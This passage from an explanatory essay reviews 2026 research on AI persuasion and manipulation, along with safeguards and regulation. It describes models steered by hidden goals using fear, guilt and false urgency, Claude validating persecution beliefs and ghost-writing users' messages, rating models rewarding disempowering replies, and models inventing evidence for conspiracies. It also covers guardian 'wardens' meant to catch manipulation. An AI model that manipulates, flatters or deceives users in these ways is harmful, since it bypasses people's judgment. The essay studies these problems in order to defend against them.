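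Advisers offer less protection if the same AI is advising them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could influence a leader's allies, constituents and social media feed, so refusing to talk to it might not help much.

An assistant that people already trust and consult also doesn't have to win their attention. Kalla's trial comes closest to testing this case and found almost no effect, but his chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up. Someone who asks an assistant where to invest their savings has already raised the subject, and may have no firm opinion to defend.

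### Counting manipulative cues

In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported nine experiments on choices of this kind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The 10,101 participants, from the United Kingdom, the United States and India, considered a public policy, divided money between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements.

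All participants first recorded an opinion. A control group then read a set of information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the model pursued a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier fund. In roughly half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the rest, they gave it the same kind of goal but did not ask for those techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

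The team then measured the use of manipulation separately from its success. To measure use, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. To measure success, they recorded whether people's opinions moved towards the hidden goal and whether they acted on those opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The petitions and purchases were not real, as the researchers explained afterwards.

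When the researchers asked the model to manipulate, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue. When they gave it a hidden goal but did not ask for manipulation, 8.8 percent still did.

The model was not reliably more successful when it manipulated more. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model beat the information cards on most measures but did not differ significantly from each other. The version told to manipulate did better at strengthening people's existing leanings about the funds and at reversing their preferences about the supplements, but showed no clear advantage on the other measures. A company that tested only its model's effect on policy opinions would have found the two versions about equally persuasive, although one used manipulative cues more than three times as often.

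The individual cues also differed in how they related to agreement. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to agree where it disparaged a group of people or made them doubt their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and these are only correlations. For instance, the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

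Success here includes any change of mind, even one caused by a sound argument, so the results don't measure how much of the model's influence was manipulative. They do show that researchers have to examine what an AI wrote as well as whether it worked, because trying to frighten someone is an attempt to bypass their judgment even if it fails.

The AI's effectiveness varied greatly by subject. It was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants found it duller and more repetitive, possibly because of its built-in safety rules. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which made them harder for the AI to outperform. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so experiments on British and American volunteers may be a poor guide to the rest of the world. The study did not cover companionship or romance,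 where users may be more vulnerable.

### Influence without a persuader

Personal conversations of that kind appear in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study of 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An automated tool rated the conversations while protecting users' privacy.

The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is worthless scrubland. It might press them into ranking economic growth above nature without distorting the facts. Or the person might keep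 their beliefs and values, but ask the AI to write their public comment and submit one that misrepresents their views.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for severely distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But if the rate were one in 2,000, a service handling 100 million conversations a week would still have 50,000 of them a week. Severe cases were more common in discussions of relationships, lifestyle and health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

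In some conversations, Claude endorsed users' elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on only one person's account. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages for them, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

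Users who rated their conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Such conversations also made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, but the kind of people who left ratings may have changed.

Potential for harm does not establish that harm occurred, and a single transcript seldom shows what a person did next. But the team did find some users who had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had written, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These people could still judge by their own standards that something had gone wrong, so their values had not been locked in. Someone who remained satisfied would be harder to identify, because they might give the same thumbs-up whether the AI had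 helped or misled them.

All of this can happen even if neither the AI nor the company wants users to believe anything in particular. Developers have commonly trained models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people rate agreement and ready-made decisions highly, training makes both more common, whatever the user believes. Sharma and colleagues tested a rating model of the kind used in this training. It was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

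An experiment on conspiracy beliefs also suggests that an AI can persuade people without being told to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers removed the AI's instruction to persuade but still let it offer relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points, not detectably less than with the original instruction. When they instead told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, far fewer people went from belief to disbelief (5.7 percent compared with 16.5 percent). The content of the answers changed people's minds, and assistants routinely provide such content without aiming to persuade anyone.

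Whether such influence counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Definitions that require intent would exclude most of it. A broader definition covers influence that exploits a person's judgment. By that definition, an assistant that validates a frightened user's belief in a plot against them is manipulating the user, while one that drafts a difficult email on request usually isn't. Sharma and colleagues also accept that people can defer to someone else's advice without losing anything important.

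Attitude surveys would miss nearly all of these cases. They measure average movement towards a position the researchers chose beforehand, whereas an agreeable assistant pushes different people in different directions. Suppose half of a group rate their trust in their employer at 40 and half at 60. If an AI confirms everyone's leanings and they move to 30 and 70, everyone has changed by 10 points but the average is still 50. The surveys would also miss rare large changes, because if one person in a thousand moves by 50 points, the average shifts by only 0.05.

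Behaviour can also change without a matching change in opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and actions such as signing petitions, and found no correlation between the AI's effects on the two. An opinion survey may therefore miss a change in behaviour, such as someone sending a partner fifty messages that an AI wrote.

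## Protections for human minds, from the 2022 proposals to the tests of 2026

Bostrom and Shulman followed their warning with a list of safeguards. Five of them apply to living people:

- stronger standards for informed consent
- restrictions on certain kinds of mental modification
- guardian AIs or special interfaces between people and highly persuasive systems
- an initial restriction on deploying extreme persuasion, until finer-grained defences are ready
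- norms, laws and technical standards against deceit, exploitation and manipulation

The list gives no detail on how any of these protections would work. Researchers have since tested some on volunteers, while others exist mainly as laws, company policies or proposals.

### Consent, warnings and changes to the mind

People can hardly consent to persuasion they don't know about. Short literacy warnings, which are not on the 2022 list, give them some of that knowledge at almost no cost.

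*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Everyone talked with an AI that tried to change their political views, mostly by arguing against their initial position. Beforehand, some participants read a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced, and that someone can instruct a model to persuade by presenting only one side. The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48.1 percent. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference.

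The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. Because the topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, the experiments can't show whether people became more discerning or just harder to persuade. A warning might also halve the effect of a sound argument, such as one that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, and people tend to stop noticing warnings they see every day.

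Maria had asked her AI coach to make her more ambitious but did not foresee how the change would affect her, and knowing the coach's aim would not have helped. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier version of a digital mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. Humans have no saved versions, but Maria could have written down what would count as a bad result and asked a friend to check a year later, though she might have avoided that friend as she avoided her colleague.

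Legal limits on mental modification have mostly concerned the brain. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Such a rule could restrict an implant that adjusts someone's motivation, but would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which affects the brain only in the way that any conversation does.

### Guardian AIs

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, May 2026) tested an AI guardian, or "warden", with 120 people. Each participant made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with a high broker fee. In the other two it was honest. Some participants also had the warden, a second model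 that read the conversation and could send them private advice. The warden could not block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning.

People chose the option that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three scenarios and by 19 in the hiring scenario, where the drop could have been due to chance. Some people would have chosen that option anyway, so 65.4 percent overstates how often the AI changed a decision, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two groups.

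The warden also reduced the success of honest assistants by 8.6 points. In hiring, it too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, it treated an honest adviser's focus on the best average return as suspicious and reinforced some people's existing worries about losses. Not all of this drop came from mistakes. People who refused a coding assistant access to a folder usually offered something narrower, such as a specific file, which may be the wiser choice.

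Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how common hidden goals are. If one conversation in 100 involved an AI with a hidden goal, then over 10,000 conversations the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, the warden would do more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five involved a hidden goal. Often they aren't, since giving a thief access to your files is worse than hiring the second-best candidate. The estimate of 8.6 points also comes from an exploratory analysis of a small study. Even so, the calculation supports using wardens for high-stakes decisions rather than leaving them on all day.

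A guardian, or warden, would be of little use against a very capable AI if it had to be equally capable. Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether this was necessary in simulations, with a weaker language model playing the user. The adversary succeeded in 34.7 percent of conversations without a warden, 13.5 percent with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the adversary. The weaker warden therefore provided most of the protection that the stronger one did.

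This is encouraging, but individual simulated users predicted people's decisions poorly. The adversary also only had to win over the user, and an AI trying to get past the warden as well might write differently.

### How to deliver a warning

Two other studies from 2026 looked more closely at the interface. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot's script included flattery, lopsided praise for one option and claims to have human memories. For some participants, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate model detected one of these tactics.

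People with no protection followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for people who got warnings they could dismiss with a click. For example, half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings, but only 13 percent of the group with dismissable warnings did. Briefing people in advance, or making them write a reply to each warning, had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Each group had only 30 people, so these two measures may still work.

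Four in five participants never flagged a message as manipulative, and the dismissable warnings did not change that. The warnings affected people's choices without making them measurably more aware of the manipulation. This is a concern for a tool meant to protect autonomy, because users may have followed the warnings much as they had followed the chatbot.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat interface that highlighted manipulative phrases, named the tactics and revealed the hidden incentives. In the study, 488 people asked an AI for advice on topics such as managing money while it covertly promoted a harmful belief. People using an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards that belief, compared with 3.3 points for those using the test interface.

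But the interface got this information from the manipulative AI's own plan, which a real guardian would not have. When the team tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers' labels agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched either set. DISARM therefore shows how much people could gain from near-perfect detection. Wachowiak's warden worked with text alone, perhaps because it could detect advice tilting towards one option without having to name the tactic. Smith and colleagues also didn't test their interface with an honest assistant, so its false alarms could do as much harm as the warden's.

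### Who guards the guardian

Whoever controls a guardian gains influence over the person it protects. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a guardian "a second layer of persuasion" and want independent auditors to examine it. They also want it to run on the user's own device, because it reads every message and could reveal which people are easiest to steer. Wachowiak and colleagues add that a warden might be biased against some value systems.

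Bostrom and Shulman note that people may be unable to verify that an honest AI is honest. They suggest chains of trust, in which each person relies on an authority able to check one system. They add that people can be more confident if the different systems agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence if a few companies had trained all the systems on similar data. People might also choose guardians that reject every challenge to their beliefs, which would produce the sealed-off groups Barnes feared.

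### Keeping the persuader to the facts

Instead of adding a guardian, which leaves the persuasive AI unchanged, developers could try to stop that AI from deceiving people. Costello and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI then argued for or against the theory.

With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was also about equally persuasive in both directions. Arguing for the truth therefore gave the AI no clear advantage on average, although arguments against the theory moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for arguments in favour.

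The researchers then told the ordinary version to use only accurate information. With this instruction, the AI arguing for conspiracies raised belief by 4.6 points, while the AI arguing against them still lowered it by 11.0. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the AI did not, and it often argued against the theory once it began to present the facts. Its effect also shrank in the conversations where it did promote the theory.

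The remaining 4.6 points show the limit of a rule against false statements. An AI can select true facts and leave out their context, as Breakey's Anna did with Bob, and a fact-checker could still approve every sentence. That matters because people are bad at spotting even plainly inaccurate claims during a conversation.

An instruction also offers no protection if someone who wants to mislead others can delete it. Behaviour built into the model is harder to remove. When Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the conspiracy in 88 to 97 percent of the relevant conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 percent, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear its case for it. Developers can evidently build a model that usually resists such instructions.

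Corrections also helped. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. The new beliefs could clearly be reversed, although outside an experiment a misled person would rarely get a correction this quick and specific.

### Company thresholds

Bostrom and Shulman proposed holding back extreme persuasion. To do that, a company has to measure how persuasive its models are before release and decide how much is too much. OpenAI once planned to do this. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests,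 which is close to extreme persuasion.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. By then, its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company considers that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It promised to handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach, and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

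Under the new criteria, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not explain which of these criteria persuasion fails. Dropping persuasion is defensible given the effects researchers have measured so far, which are moderate and mostly fade. It is harder to defend for extreme persuasion, because the lock-in argument concerns a harm that people lose the will to remedy. OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of abilities that need more research before they qualify for tracking.

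OpenAI was still relying on the April 2025 framework when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold could cover a model that reliably talks people out of their savings, but it would probably miss one that manipulates often with little success, or one that seriously misleads a small number of vulnerable users. DeepMind's experiments on Gemini 3 Pro suggest that this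 gap matters, because the model used manipulative cues far more often when told to but was not reliably more successful.

### European rules

OpenAI is again including manipulation in its planning because of European rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The definition covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, so it could include an AI that deceives a minister or one that floods an election with propaganda.

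OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and a California law, lists the same four risks. It describes tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

This preference makes sense because a test of the model alone can't show whether someone will run a thousand fake accounts with it. Monitoring might expose such a network, but it is less likely to catch an assistant misleading one user, because the conversation may look like ordinary advice. OpenAI also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. And monitoring begins only after the public has access, whereas Bostrom and Shulman wanted developers to hold back extreme persuasion until defences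 existed.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, goes further and bans some AI systems. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

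The ban would clearly cover an AI broker that lied to customers and cost them their savings, but not a campaign chatbot that openly argued its side with accurate facts, even if it won many votes. Many of the cases that Sharma and colleagues found would be harder to decide. The ban covers effects as well as objectives, but the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about an assistant that learned to flatter users because flattery earned good ratings. Someone would also have to show that the flattery changed a decision and was likely to cause significant harm, which would be difficult if the user remained satisfied.

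### Freedom of thought and the risk of overprotection

Some lawyers and ethicists want to protect the mind more directly. International human rights law already guarantees freedom of thought, but courts have rarely had to decide what that means for new technology. Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed in a 2021 report that the right include freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a set of new rights in response to neurotechnology. One, cognitive liberty, would let people make their own decisions about using it and refuse its coercive use.

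These rights can conflict. A smoker who wants an AI to help remove a craving is exercising cognitive liberty, and a strict ban on changing people's motives would take that choice away. A right against impermissible alteration also needs a standard for what is impermissible. If the standard were too broad, a government could call an opposition party's most effective arguments manipulation and suppress them in the name of protecting voters.

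Even well-meant protections can have this problem. Costello and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to assess the conspiracy theories their participants named, and it rated 91 percent false and 2 percent true. A model that refused to argue for any of these theories would usually be right, but it would also keep some people from hearing the case for a conspiracy that really happened.

A warden that only gives advice is easier to justify than a filter that removes messages, because the user still sees the argument and makes the decision. Rules about methods, such as a ban on hidden aims or invented evidence, also leave people free to argue for any conclusion. Bostrom and Shulman think rival groups might agree on fair ways to establish the facts if they act early, while each still expects the facts to support its own side. Someone would still have to decide which omissions are misleading, and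 the people ruled against may well consider the decision censorship.
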